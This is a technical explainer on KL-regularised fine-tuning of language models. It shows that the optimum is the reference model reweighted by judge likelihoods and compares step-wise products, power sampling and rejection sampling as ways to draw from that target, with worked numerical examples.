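# Sampling from a language model reweighted by judge likelihoods, without reinforcement learning

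## The target: a reference model reweighted by judges

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is a common way to fine-tune a language model. It starts with a model that already writes fluent text and trains it towards a higher average score under a chosen reward, while the penalty keeps it close to the starting model. Unusually for a training problem, this one has a simple, exact solution, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each text by a factor that depends only on the reward, then rescales the results so they sum to one. If the reward is the log-probability that other language models assign to the text, the solution is a product of models. Anyone who can compute the factor can use classical sampling methods to draw from the solution, or from something near it, without reinforcement learning.

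### The objective

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It draws each token from a distribution that depends on the text so far, and stops when it draws a special end-of-string symbol. Multiplying the probabilities of these draws gives the probability of the whole string, so a language model is also a distribution over complete strings. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition to combine models that split text into different tokens, which is possible because the models all assign probabilities to the same strings.

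Let $y$ be a whole response to some fixed prompt. The *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the language model before reinforcement learning. The *policy* $\pi$ is the model in training, again seen as a distribution over whole responses. The *reward* $r(y)$ is a number for each response, and here it comes from a *judge*: a second language model or classifier whose probability for some text serves as the score. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model:

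$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and the order of the arguments matters. A policy that often writes what the reference model almost never writes has a large $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$; one that has merely dropped half of the reference model's responses has a modest one. Training then maximises

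$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta > 0$ is an exchange rate: each nat of divergence costs $\beta$ units of reward.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) traces this objective to work on optimal control by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), which Ziegler and colleagues applied to language models in 2019. Some recent methods for training reasoning models drop the penalty because their developers consider it too conservative for long chains of thought. Setting $\beta = 0$ removes the reference model from the objective. If several responses then tie for the highest reward, every distribution over them scores equally well.

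### The optimum and the loss against it

Define the *weight* of a response as $w(y) = \exp(r(y)/\beta)$, so that $r(y) = \beta\log w(y)$. Substituting this into the objective merges its two terms:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y)}\right].$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominator does not sum to one. Its sum is the *normalising constant* $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y)$, which is also the average weight of a response from the reference model. Dividing by $Z$ gives a proper distribution, the *target*:

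$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y)}{Z}.$$

Replacing $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y)$ by $Z\,\pi^*(y)$ in the previous line yields

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Only the second term depends on the policy, and it is never positive. It reaches zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and nowhere else. The target is therefore the unique optimum, its score is $\beta\log Z$, and any other policy falls short of it by

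$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) derives the same identity as an average over prompts. The proof's one condition, which Dymetman states explicitly, is that the reward must have an upper bound, since otherwise $Z$ could be infinite.

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the target unchanged, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor, which dividing by $Z$ cancels. Doubling both the reward and $\beta$ also leaves the target unchanged. As $\beta$ grows, the target approaches the reference model. As $\beta$ shrinks, the target concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those to which the reference model gives nonzero probability.

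The identity holds for every policy, including a network that cannot represent $\pi^*$ exactly. Such a network can at best minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, the *policy-to-target KL*, which penalises a policy heavily for producing responses that are rare under the target but only lightly for omitting common ones. Dymetman illustrates this with five responses, three of them valid, and a reward of 1 for validity. As $\beta$ shrinks, the target approaches the reference model restricted to valid responses. One candidate policy is close to that limit, at a total variation distance (half the summed absolute differences in probability) of 0.07, but 7 per cent of its output is invalid. Another puts 88 per cent of its probability on a single response and is at a distance of 0.54, but only 2 per cent of its output is invalid. For small enough $\beta$, the second policy has the lower policy-to-target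 KL.

### Judges as factors

Suppose now that the reward is a weighted sum of log-likelihoods from several judges, $r(y) = \sum_i \lambda_i \log p_i(y)$, where $\lambda_i > 0$ sets the influence of judge $i$. Exponentiating turns the sum into a product:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\prod_i p_i(y)^{\lambda_i/\beta}.$$

Log-probabilities never exceed zero, which gives the upper bound the proof needs and keeps every weight between 0 and 1. If any judge gives a response probability zero, the response's weight is zero. Chan and colleagues call products "consensus-seeking" for this reason, in contrast to an average of models, which still gives a response appreciable probability when only one model does.

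The reinforcement-learning target is nonetheless sharper than a consensus distribution. Chan and colleagues show that a product of models whose exponents sum to one is the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of KL divergences to those models. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) shows that if the penalty is a weighted average of divergences from several reference models, the optimum is such a product, their weighted geometric mean, times the exponentiated reward. A model used as a judge instead of a second reference adds its exponent $\lambda_i/\beta$ to the reference model's exponent of 1. The exponents therefore sum to $1 + \sum_i\lambda_i/\beta$, and the target is the consensus distribution raised to that power and renormalised. If the reference model judges itself, the target is a power distribution, meaning $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ raised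 to a power above 1 and renormalised.

For example, suppose each response has two tokens, first *a* or *b*, then *c* or *d*. The reference model assigns probability 0.5 to each first token and 0.9 to *c* after either one. The judge assigns probability 0.8 to *a*, 0.9 to *d* after *a*, and 0.9 to *c* after *b*. With one judge and $\lambda = \beta = 1$, the weight of a response is the probability the judge assigns to it.

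| Response | Reference model | Judge | Product | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ac* | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.036 | 0.234 |
| *ad* | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.036 | 0.234 |
| *bc* | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.081 | 0.526 |
| *bd* | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | $Z$ = 0.154 | 1 |

The most common response in the target is *bc*, which is acceptable under both the reference model and the judge. The judge rates *ad* highest, and *ac* is at least as probable as *bc* under the reference model. In the target, *ad* and *ac* are equally probable, because *ad* has a judge probability nine times higher and a reference probability nine times lower.

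The target scores $\log 0.154 = -1.871$ on the objective. The untrained reference model scores $-2.120$, which is 0.249 nats lower. A policy that always answers *ad* has the highest expected reward but scores $-3.324$, which is 1.453 nats below the target, a shortfall almost six times as large. The reference model gives *ad* only one time in twenty, so the penalty for always giving it outweighs the reward. The balance depends on $\beta$. Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 squares the judge's probabilities, so the target probabilities become 0.066, 0.597, 0.336 and 0.0005, and *ad* becomes the most likely response.

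### The likelihood of what?

"The judge's log-likelihood" can mean the log-probability the judge assigns to the response itself, as in the example, or to some fixed text that comes after the response, such as the verdict "correct" or a known answer.

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, train a small language model without human labels by rewarding it with the likelihood of its response under a separate, frozen verifier model. Training lowers the response's negative log-likelihood per token under the verifier, which they call cross-model entropy. Two other language models compared the trained models' answers with those of the same models before training, and the trained models won 52.5 to 71.4 per cent of the time across four model families. A verifier with random weights gave a smaller gain than any trained one, so most of the benefit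 came from what the verifier had learned.

A likely response is not always a true one, however. Asked for the capital of Australia, one model had answered "Canberra" and stopped; after training it gave Canberra and then went on, in fluent prose, to place the city on the northern coast with over three million inhabitants. Gorbett and Shirazi also spell out what such a reward does to a policy. For the summed log-likelihood under a judge $p$,

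$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log p(y)] = -H(\pi) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is. The reward pulls the policy towards the judge and at the same time penalises variety, which is why the exponents above sum to more than one. A KL penalty would hold this in check, but the experiments set its coefficient to zero. They also rescaled the reward at each token position, a variant with no closed form. The trained models are therefore evidence that the reward is useful, and no evidence about how closely training approaches $\pi^*$.

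Rewarding the probability of a fixed text $c$ given the response leads to a target with a familiar shape. With $\lambda = \beta = 1$ it is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p(c\mid y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,p(c\mid y')},$$

which is Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $p(c\mid y)$ is the likelihood, and the target is the distribution of reference responses given that the verdict was $c$. The normalising constant has a plain meaning too: it is the chance that a response from the reference model receives that verdict. If $\lambda/\beta$ is 2, the target is what one would believe after two independent judges had returned the same verdict.

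Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, use exactly this posterior, with written praise as the fixed text. For a coding request, the praise might call the code correct, efficient and compact. They note that the likelihood of the praise can be computed only once the response is complete, so it cannot guide generation token by token. They therefore train a second model, by ordinary supervised learning, to write responses given the feedback that followed them.

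Known answers supply fixed texts on a larger scale. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) has a model write a chain of thought, then uses the log-probability of the reference answer as the reward. With a frozen judge, the target is the reference model's distribution over chains of thought, conditioned on their leading to the right answer. This closed form assumes that the judge stays fixed, but the paper uses the policy itself as the judge, so the reward changes during training and the gradient gains a second term that amounts to supervised training on the answer. Of the rewards compared, only log-probability worked both on mathematics problems with short checkable answers and on long free-form answers.

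The likelihood of the response itself can be made to fit the Bayesian form by treating $p(y)$ as the chance that an independent draw from the judge would be exactly $y$. In the four-response example, $Z = 0.154$ is then the chance that a draw from the reference model matches a draw from the judge. For all but very short responses, such a match is extremely unlikely, and it would be unnatural to think of it as evidence. A fixed short verdict, however, may have a likelihood near one half. The algebra is the same in both cases, but the weights can differ by many orders of magnitude.

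*Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (Hongler and Emil, 2025) builds a family of tasks from such scores by adding and subtracting log-likelihoods. One task scores a hint by comparing how probable the solution is with the hint and without it. The term without the hint is the same for every hint, so it is absorbed into $Z$, and the target is a posterior over hints given the solution. Reverse prompting, the search for a prompt that would have led to a given text, has the same form. Contrastive generation looks for text that is probable under one model and improbable under another. It scores the response itself and gives one judge a negative $\lambda$, so the weight no longer has an automatic upper bound. A response to which the second model assigns almost no probability can have a very large weight, and the target exists only if such responses are rare enough under the reference model.

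### Averaged and squashed scores

Practitioners often divide a log-likelihood by the number of tokens. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) explains why. Its language-model experiment derived each model's belief about two candidate responses from their log-probabilities. Summed over tokens, these differed by tens of nats between responses of different lengths. A gap of 20 nats is a likelihood ratio of almost 500 million, which puts nearly all the belief on one response whatever its content. The experiment therefore used the mean log-probability per token.

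Averaging still yields a target of the form $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y)/Z$, because the derivation doesn't depend on how the reward is computed. For a judge that scores the response itself, the weight becomes $p(y)^{1/(\beta|y|)}$, where $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens. The exponent now varies with length, so the weight is no longer a fixed power of the judge's distribution. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the judge assigns an average log-likelihood of $-1$ nat per token to two responses, one with 10 tokens and one with 50. Summing makes the shorter response's weight $e^{40}$ times larger, while averaging makes the two weights equal. Averaging is often closer to what a developer wants, but the resulting target is no longer a product of models.

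When the text is a fixed, known answer, its length does not depend on the response. For any one prompt, dividing by that length therefore only rescales $\beta$, and the target remains a posterior that gives the evidence less weight. Across prompts, however, prompts with long answers get a relatively stronger penalty.

Replacing the log-likelihood with the raw probability $p$ of the answer, a reward that Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested, changes the target more. The weight is then $\exp(p/\beta)$, which lies between 1 and $e^{1/\beta}$, so a response that makes the answer impossible keeps a weight of 1, whereas the log-likelihood would give it a weight of 0. In the four-response example at $\beta = 1$, the target becomes 0.413, 0.087, 0.457 and 0.043, which hardly differs from the reference model. For long answers, every probability is close to zero, so all the weights are close to 1 and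 the reward barely distinguishes between responses. Training with this reward stalled on long answers.

The same distinction applies to verifiers that return 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. If the 0 and 1 are probabilities of the verdict "correct", the reward is their logarithm, wrong responses get weight zero, and the target is the reference model restricted to correct answers. If the 0 and 1 are themselves the reward, wrong responses get weight 1 and correct ones get weight $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$, if the reference model is right 10 per cent of the time, this target is right only 23 per cent of the time. Dymetman proves that this target approaches the restricted reference model as $\beta$ goes to zero, but does not equal it at any positive $\beta$.

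### The Bayesian reading and the quarrel over diversity

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) extended the Bayesian interpretation to any reward. The reference model is the prior, $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ serves as the evidence, and training is variational inference, which searches the distributions a network can represent for the one closest to the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which restates the proof for whole agent trajectories, notes that the mathematics was already known in the literature on control as inference. For language models, the 2022 paper added a separation between choosing the target and approximating it. A bad result can come from a target that fails to capture what people want or from a poor approximation to a good target. Training is one way to approximate the target, and another is to sample from the reference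 model and discard or reweight the results.

Korbak and colleagues also drew the stronger conclusion that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for fine-tuning language models. Maximising reward alone produces a policy that repeats its single highest-reward response, which they argue would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect. As evidence, they cite losses of fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. They add that methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning do about as well as KL-penalised training, so the good results seem to come from minimising the divergence.

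Other alignment researchers objected that collapse onto the best response is often desirable, because the best action is not random. Someone who needs ten different attempts at a problem can reward each attempt for solving it given that the earlier ones failed, so near-duplicates score badly. On this view, if diversity is valuable, the objective should include it directly, because closeness to a distribution of web text is a crude substitute. Korbak and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, where they say that in translation or summarisation one may care only about the single best output. They reply that one can still use a full distribution to measure a model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

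The penalty also has justifications other than diversity. If the reward is a flawed proxy, staying near the reference model limits how far the policy can exploit the flaws. And for anyone who wants a predictor rather than an agent, a posterior is the natural target, since it is the original model updated on one more piece of information. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) takes this second view but doubts that explicit penalties matter much in practice, because stopping training early at a chosen KL distance has nearly the same effect. It cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that an explicit penalty increased proxy reward at a given KL distance but did not increase true reward.

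The closed form supports the objection about diversity, because the penalty guarantees a varied policy only if the target is varied, and that depends on $\beta$. In the four-response example at $\beta = 0.1$, the target puts more than 99.99 per cent of its probability on *ad*, so a policy that matched it perfectly would look collapsed. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that under common settings, such as a weak penalty with equal rewards for all correct answers, the target itself concentrates its probability on a few responses. Their method, MARA, replaces it with a target designed to have several peaks, so that training optimises for diversity directly.

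## Why multiplying next-token probabilities misses the target

A simple way to try to sample from a product of models is to multiply their next-token probabilities, rescale the results to sum to one, draw a token and repeat. This usually samples from the wrong distribution because it rescales at every token, while the target multiplies the probabilities of whole responses and rescales only once. The method's advantages are that it needs no training and takes one pass through each model per token.

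Take one judge $p$ with $\lambda = \beta = 1$, and let $h$ be the response so far. The shortcut draws the next token $v$ with probability

$$s(v\mid h) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid h)\,p(v\mid h)}{L(h)}, \qquad L(h) = \sum_{v'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(v'\mid h)\,p(v'\mid h).$$

In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) call the resulting distribution over responses a local product of experts and the target a global product of experts. Plainer names are the step-wise product and the whole-string product.

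In the four-response example, the reference model gives *a* and *b* a probability of 0.5 each as the first token, and the judge gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The products are 0.4 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. After *a*, the reference model gives *c* 0.9 and *d* 0.1, and the judge gives the reverse, so the shortcut picks each half the time. After *b*, both models give *c* the higher probability, and the shortcut picks it 98.8 per cent of the time.

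| | Reference model | Step-wise product | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ac* | 0.45 | 0.400 | 0.234 |
| *ad* | 0.05 | 0.400 | 0.234 |
| *bc* | 0.45 | 0.198 | 0.526 |
| *bd* | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Starts with *a* | 50% | 80% | 47% |
| Policy-to-target KL (nats) | 0.249 | 0.234 | 0 |

The shortcut starts with *a* 80 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the target. Its policy-to-target KL is 0.234 nats, barely better than the unmodified reference model's 0.249. The whole error arises at the first token. Given that token, the second token has the same probabilities under the shortcut as under the target, because no later tokens remain on which the models' predictions could differ.

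### The missing factor

To find the target's probability for a next token, one adds up the target probabilities of all the responses that continue with it. The sum is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid h)\,p(v\mid h)\,A(hv), \qquad A(hv) = \sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid hv)\,p(z\mid hv),$$

where $z$ runs over every way of completing the response. The factor $A$ is the chance that the reference model and the judge, continuing independently from the same point, would write exactly the same thing. In the example it is 0.18 after *a* and 0.82 after *b*. Multiplying the first-token products of 0.4 and 0.1 by these factors gives 0.072 and 0.082, which rescale to the target's 47 and 53 per cent. The shortcut leaves $A$ out. Loula and colleagues point out that step-by-step sampling would be exact if each partial response carried the average score of its completions, the quantity that a twist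 function estimates, but computing this average exactly is usually out of reach.

It is much easier to correct a response once it is complete. Multiplying the step-wise probabilities together shows that

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,s(y)\prod_t L(y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. In the example, the product of the $L$ terms is 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 for responses that start with *a* and 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41 for those that start with *b*, so a sample starting with *b* should count about 4.6 times as much. The sampler computes every $L$ anyway in order to rescale, which makes the correction almost free. It cannot, however, supply good responses that the sampler never drew.

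The shortcut can also be worse than sampling from the reference model unchanged. This happens if the first-token probabilities stay the same, but both models spread their probability evenly over the same four continuations after *a* and always write the same single continuation after *b*. The judge then gives every response a probability of 0.2, which is 0.8 × 0.25 for each response starting with *a* and 0.2 × 1 for the one starting with *b*. Equal weights change nothing, so the reference model is already the target. The shortcut still starts with *a* 80 per cent of the time instead of 50, which gives it a KL divergence of 0.193 nats from the target. The two models agree completely about what may follow *a*, but each continuation is less likely there because there are more of them.

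When the judge returns only 0 or 1, the step-wise product becomes masking, which removes forbidden tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) shows how this goes wrong with the prompt "The Fed says" and a ban on words of more than five letters. One masked completion began "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". The mask allowed "mortg" because it has only five letters, but then blocked "mortgage", the natural way to finish the word. A sampler that targeted the whole-string product instead wrote "it will buy $100B in debt per month", because it gave more weight to openings that short words could complete.

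### An experiment with two prompts

Lew and colleagues also describe a task called prompt intersection, where a completion must be likely under several prompts at once. Chan and colleagues used it to compare the two products on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Their prompts were "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", so the product should favour physicists who also wrote books. GPT-2 with one prompt serves as the reference model, and GPT-2 with the other serves as the judge.

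They generated 200 completions ending in a full stop and gave each a step-wise score and a whole-string score. They then compared both scores with the probability of the same completion after a prompt that states both conditions, "My favorite physicist and author is". The whole-string scores correlated with this probability at 0.958, while the step-wise scores correlated at only 0.090, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

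The step-wise product gave too much probability to completions such as "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." The word "a" is a plausible start after either prompt, so its product is high at the first step. But a vast number of continuations can follow "a", and the chance that both prompts lead to the same one is small. Far fewer continuations are likely after "Carl".

Chan and colleagues found the completions by beam search, which extends the highest-scoring partial texts and discards the rest. The search was guided by the step-wise score, so the completions were not random samples from either product. All 200 therefore did fairly well on that score, and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken a correlation. The 0.958 may also be partly due to the measure used, since the same model scores the same strings after very similar prompts. The whole-string scores were normalised among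 the 200 completions because summing over all possible strings is infeasible. Dividing every score by the same total does not affect a correlation, but it means the experiment gives no estimate of the KL divergence between the step-wise product and the target. The experiment illustrates the error well but provides little evidence of its typical size.

### Low temperature and the power distribution

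If the reference model is its own judge, the whole-string product is the power distribution with exponent $\alpha = 1 + \lambda/\beta$. The step-wise product raises each next-token probability to the power $\alpha$ and rescales, which is ordinary sampling at temperature $1/\alpha$. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that the two differ. The power distribution raises the probability of each complete path to the power $\alpha$, then adds up the results for all paths that pass through a token. Low-temperature sampling adds up the path probabilities first, then raises the total to the power $\alpha$. Low-temperature sampling therefore favours tokens with many unlikely continuations, while the power distribution favours tokens with a few likely ones.

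Suppose the reference model gives *a* a probability of 0.6 and *b* 0.4, with four equally likely continuations after *a* and only one after *b*. Each response that starts with *a* has a probability of 0.15, and the single response that starts with *b* has 0.4. With $\alpha = 2$, low-temperature sampling squares the first-token probabilities, giving weights of 0.36 and 0.16, so it starts with *a* 69 per cent of the time. The power distribution squares the probabilities of whole responses. The four responses that start with *a* have a total weight of 4 × 0.0225 = 0.09, and the one that starts with *b* has 0.16, so *a* comes first only 36 per cent of the time.

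Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, express the gap through the Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For a distribution $q$ and an order $\alpha > 1$ it is

$$H_\alpha(q) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_z q(z)^\alpha.$$

The entropy is zero if one outcome is certain and $\log n$ if $n$ outcomes are equally likely. For $\alpha = 2$, the sum is the chance that two independent draws from $q$ are the same. As the order $\alpha$ increases, the entropy depends increasingly on only the most likely outcomes. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the entropy approaches the Shannon entropy.

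Now let $q_a$ be the reference model's distribution over everything that can follow token $a$, and $q_b$ the same for token $b$. Tomihari and Sato prove that

$$\frac{\text{odds of } a \text{ against } b \text{ under the power distribution}}{\text{odds of } a \text{ against } b \text{ at temperature } 1/\alpha} = \exp\big((1-\alpha)\,(H_\alpha(q_a) - H_\alpha(q_b))\big).$$

The proof starts from the weight of token $a$ under the power distribution, which is its own probability to the power $\alpha$ times $\sum_z q_a(z)^\alpha$. Low-temperature sampling has only the first factor, so the odds between two tokens under the two methods differ by the ratio of the tokens' sums. By the definition of Rényi entropy, each sum is the exponential of $1-\alpha$ times the entropy of the token's continuations. Since $1-\alpha$ is negative, the token whose continuations have higher entropy has lower odds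 under the power distribution than under low-temperature sampling. In the example above, the entropies are $\log 4$ and 0, so the correction divides the odds by 4, from 2.25 to 0.5625. At $\alpha = 4$, the exponent in Tomihari and Sato's main experiments, a difference of one nat in Rényi entropy changes the odds by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20.

*Reasoning with Sampling* illustrated the gap with tokens whose possible continuations were extreme opposites. Tomihari and Sato showed that less extreme differences can also reverse which token is more likely. They built an artificial distribution with 64 possible first tokens, each followed by 256 possible continuations of varying likelihood, and calculated the odds exactly under both low temperature and the power distribution. For some pairs of tokens, low temperature gave the higher probability to the more common token, while the power distribution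 gave it to the rarer one, whose continuations were more concentrated. The mismatch widened as $\alpha$ grew. An artificial distribution cannot show how often this happens in real text, which depends on how much the entropies of competing continuations differ.

*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) writes the same correction as a factor for the likelihood of future completions, and notes that the two distributions are the same at the final token. At earlier tokens, computing the factor exactly requires summing over every possible continuation. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that approximate samplers still fail to match the power distribution with realistic amounts of compute.

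### When the shortcut does no harm

The step-wise product is exact if, at every step, the missing factor $A$ is the same for every possible next token. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) states this condition for the power distribution. In the four-response example, the reference model meets this condition when it is also used as the judge, because *c* has probability 0.9 after either first token. In that case, lowering the model's temperature produces the power distribution exactly.

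The shortcut is also nearly exact if every $L$ is close to 1, because there is then little to rescale. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) relies on this. A tokeniser splits any given text into tokens in one standard way, but a language model also gives a little probability to non-standard splits. The paper removes these by masking at each step. According to the paper, the result should be close to the whole-string version because the excluded probability is usually tiny. Longer responses need $L$ to be closer to 1. For two responses of 1,000 tokens, the corrections can differ by a factor of more than 20,000 if $L$ varies between 0.99 and 1, but by a factor of at most about 2.7 if $L$ varies between 0.999 and 1.

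Sometimes the developer's target is itself a step-wise rule. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, want a large model to behave as if it had never seen certain data, so that its financial forecasts of past events do not draw on knowledge of what happened next. They fine-tune one small model on material to keep and another on material to forget. At each step they multiply the large model's next-token probabilities by the ratio of the two small models' probabilities, raised to an adjustable power. If that ratio exactly matched the ratio of the desired model's probabilities to the large model's, the products would sum to one without rescaling, and the step-wise and whole-string products would be identical. The small models only approximate this ratio, but the method sharply reduced recall of memorised company mergers, with almost no loss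 on a test of general knowledge.

A distorted distribution can produce better text. Top-k sampling and nucleus sampling, two common decoding methods, discard unlikely next tokens and rescale the rest. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens, and nucleus keeps just enough to reach a fixed total probability. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) reports that versions that rescale only once, over whole strings, mostly did worse than the ordinary ones. Low temperature is also a reasonable substitute for the power distribution, at least on mathematics problems, where it brought most of the gain in accuracy that Tomihari and Sato obtained from approximate power sampling. But when the output had to satisfy strict conditions, in tasks such as writing database queries and designing molecules, Loula and colleagues found that correcting for the step-wise rescaling improved performance.

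Even when the goal is the whole-string product, the token-level product can still serve as a proposal, a source of candidates to correct later. In *Diffusion Language Model Parallel Decoding via Product-of-Experts Bridge*, Shi, Trippe and colleagues (2026) use a token-level product as an intermediate step between a fast model that drafts several tokens in parallel and a slower, more accurate one that writes them in order. They first filter the drafts to better match the product, then reweight those that remain to better match the slower model. The method kept at least 95 per cent of the slower model's accuracy at twice its speed.

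## Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws exact samples from the target. It generates whole responses from the reference model and keeps each one with a probability set by the judge's score. It needs no training and never computes $Z$, but it may discard millions of responses for each one it keeps. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, trace the method to John von Neumann's 1951 work.

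### The algorithm and its proof

Choose a number $M$ at least as large as every weight, then:

1. Draw a response $y$ from the reference model and compute $w(y)$.
2. Draw a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. If $u \le w(y)/M$, output $y$. Otherwise discard it and go back to step 1.

In any one round, the chance of drawing $y$ and keeping it is

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\frac{w(y)}{M} = \frac{Z}{M}\,\pi^*(y).$$

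The target sums to one, so summing the probability $\pi^*(y)Z/M$ of drawing and accepting $y$ over all responses gives an acceptance rate of $Z/M$. Dividing by this rate gives $\pi^*(y)$ as the probability of $y$ among accepted responses, so they follow the target exactly. Each accepted response takes $M/Z$ draws on average.

In the four-response example, 1,000 draws give the following on average:

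| Response | Drawn | Kept with $M$ = 1 | Kept with $M$ = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ac* | 450 | 36 | 50 |
| *ad* | 50 | 36 | 50 |
| *bc* | 450 | 81 | 112.5 |
| *bd* | 50 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 154 | 213.9 |

With $M = 1$ the sampler accepts 15.4 per cent of draws, or one in 6.5. With $M = 0.72$, the largest judge probability, it accepts 21.4 per cent, or one in 4.7. The proportions are the same in both columns.

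*Optimal Redundancy in Exact Channel Synthesis* (2024) also proves that the accepted sample is independent of the number of draws it took. A developer can therefore cap the number of draws without biasing the responses, provided a run that reaches the cap without accepting a draw returns nothing. With $M = 1$ in the example, fewer than 1 per cent of runs capped at 28 draws fail.

### Why a likelihood always permits M = 1

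For an arbitrary reward, choosing $M$ requires knowing the highest weight any possible string could have before drawing samples. With a log-likelihood reward, weights never exceed 1, so $M = 1$ is always valid. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) uses this bound when the weight is a classifier's probability.

If the judge scores the fixed verdict "correct" and $\lambda = \beta = 1$, the algorithm generates a response, samples one verdict from the judge, and keeps the response if the verdict is "correct". If $\lambda/\beta = 2$, it samples two verdicts and keeps the response only if both are "correct". If responses from the reference model receive that verdict half the time, the single-verdict version has to generate two responses on average to keep one, regardless of their length.

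If the judge scores the response itself, a response is accepted with the probability that the judge would generate exactly that response. For a 100-token response with an average log-likelihood of $-1$ nat per token, this probability is $e^{-100}$, or about one in $10^{43}$. A smaller $M$ would raise it, but requires knowing the judge's most probable string, and finding that string is a hard search problem. Averaging the log-likelihood over tokens raises the probability to $e^{-1}$, or 37 per cent, but changes the target distribution.

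When the judge scores the response, the sampler can abandon bad drafts early by accepting each token with the judge's probability for that token and stopping at the first rejection. The chance of finishing a draft is still the product of these probabilities, so the output is exact, and most failed drafts now end after a few tokens. After a rejection, the sampler has to restart the whole response, because redrawing only the rejected token would sample from the step-wise product instead of the target.

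### A floor on the number of draws

Since $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = w(y)/Z$, the expected number of draws with the smallest valid $M$ is the largest ratio of target to reference probability. In the example, *ad* has the largest ratio, $0.234/0.05 \approx 4.7$.

A cleverer acceptance rule cannot beat that figure. Goc and Flamich (2024), in *On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers*, prove this in work on data compression. They consider any procedure that examines independent draws $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ in turn, decides when to stop from what it has seen so far, and outputs the last draw. If $K$ is the number of draws it examines, then for any response $y$

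$$\pi^*(y) = \sum_k \Pr(K = k,\, y_k = y) \le \sum_k \Pr(K \ge k,\, y_k = y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\mathbb{E}[K].$$

The inequality holds because the right-hand side counts every appearance of $y$, including those the procedure does not output. A sampler cannot output a response such as *ad* more often than it draws it. The last step holds because the decision to make draw $k$ depends only on earlier draws. Dividing by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ shows that $\mathbb{E}[K]$ is at least the ratio for every response, and so at least the largest ratio.

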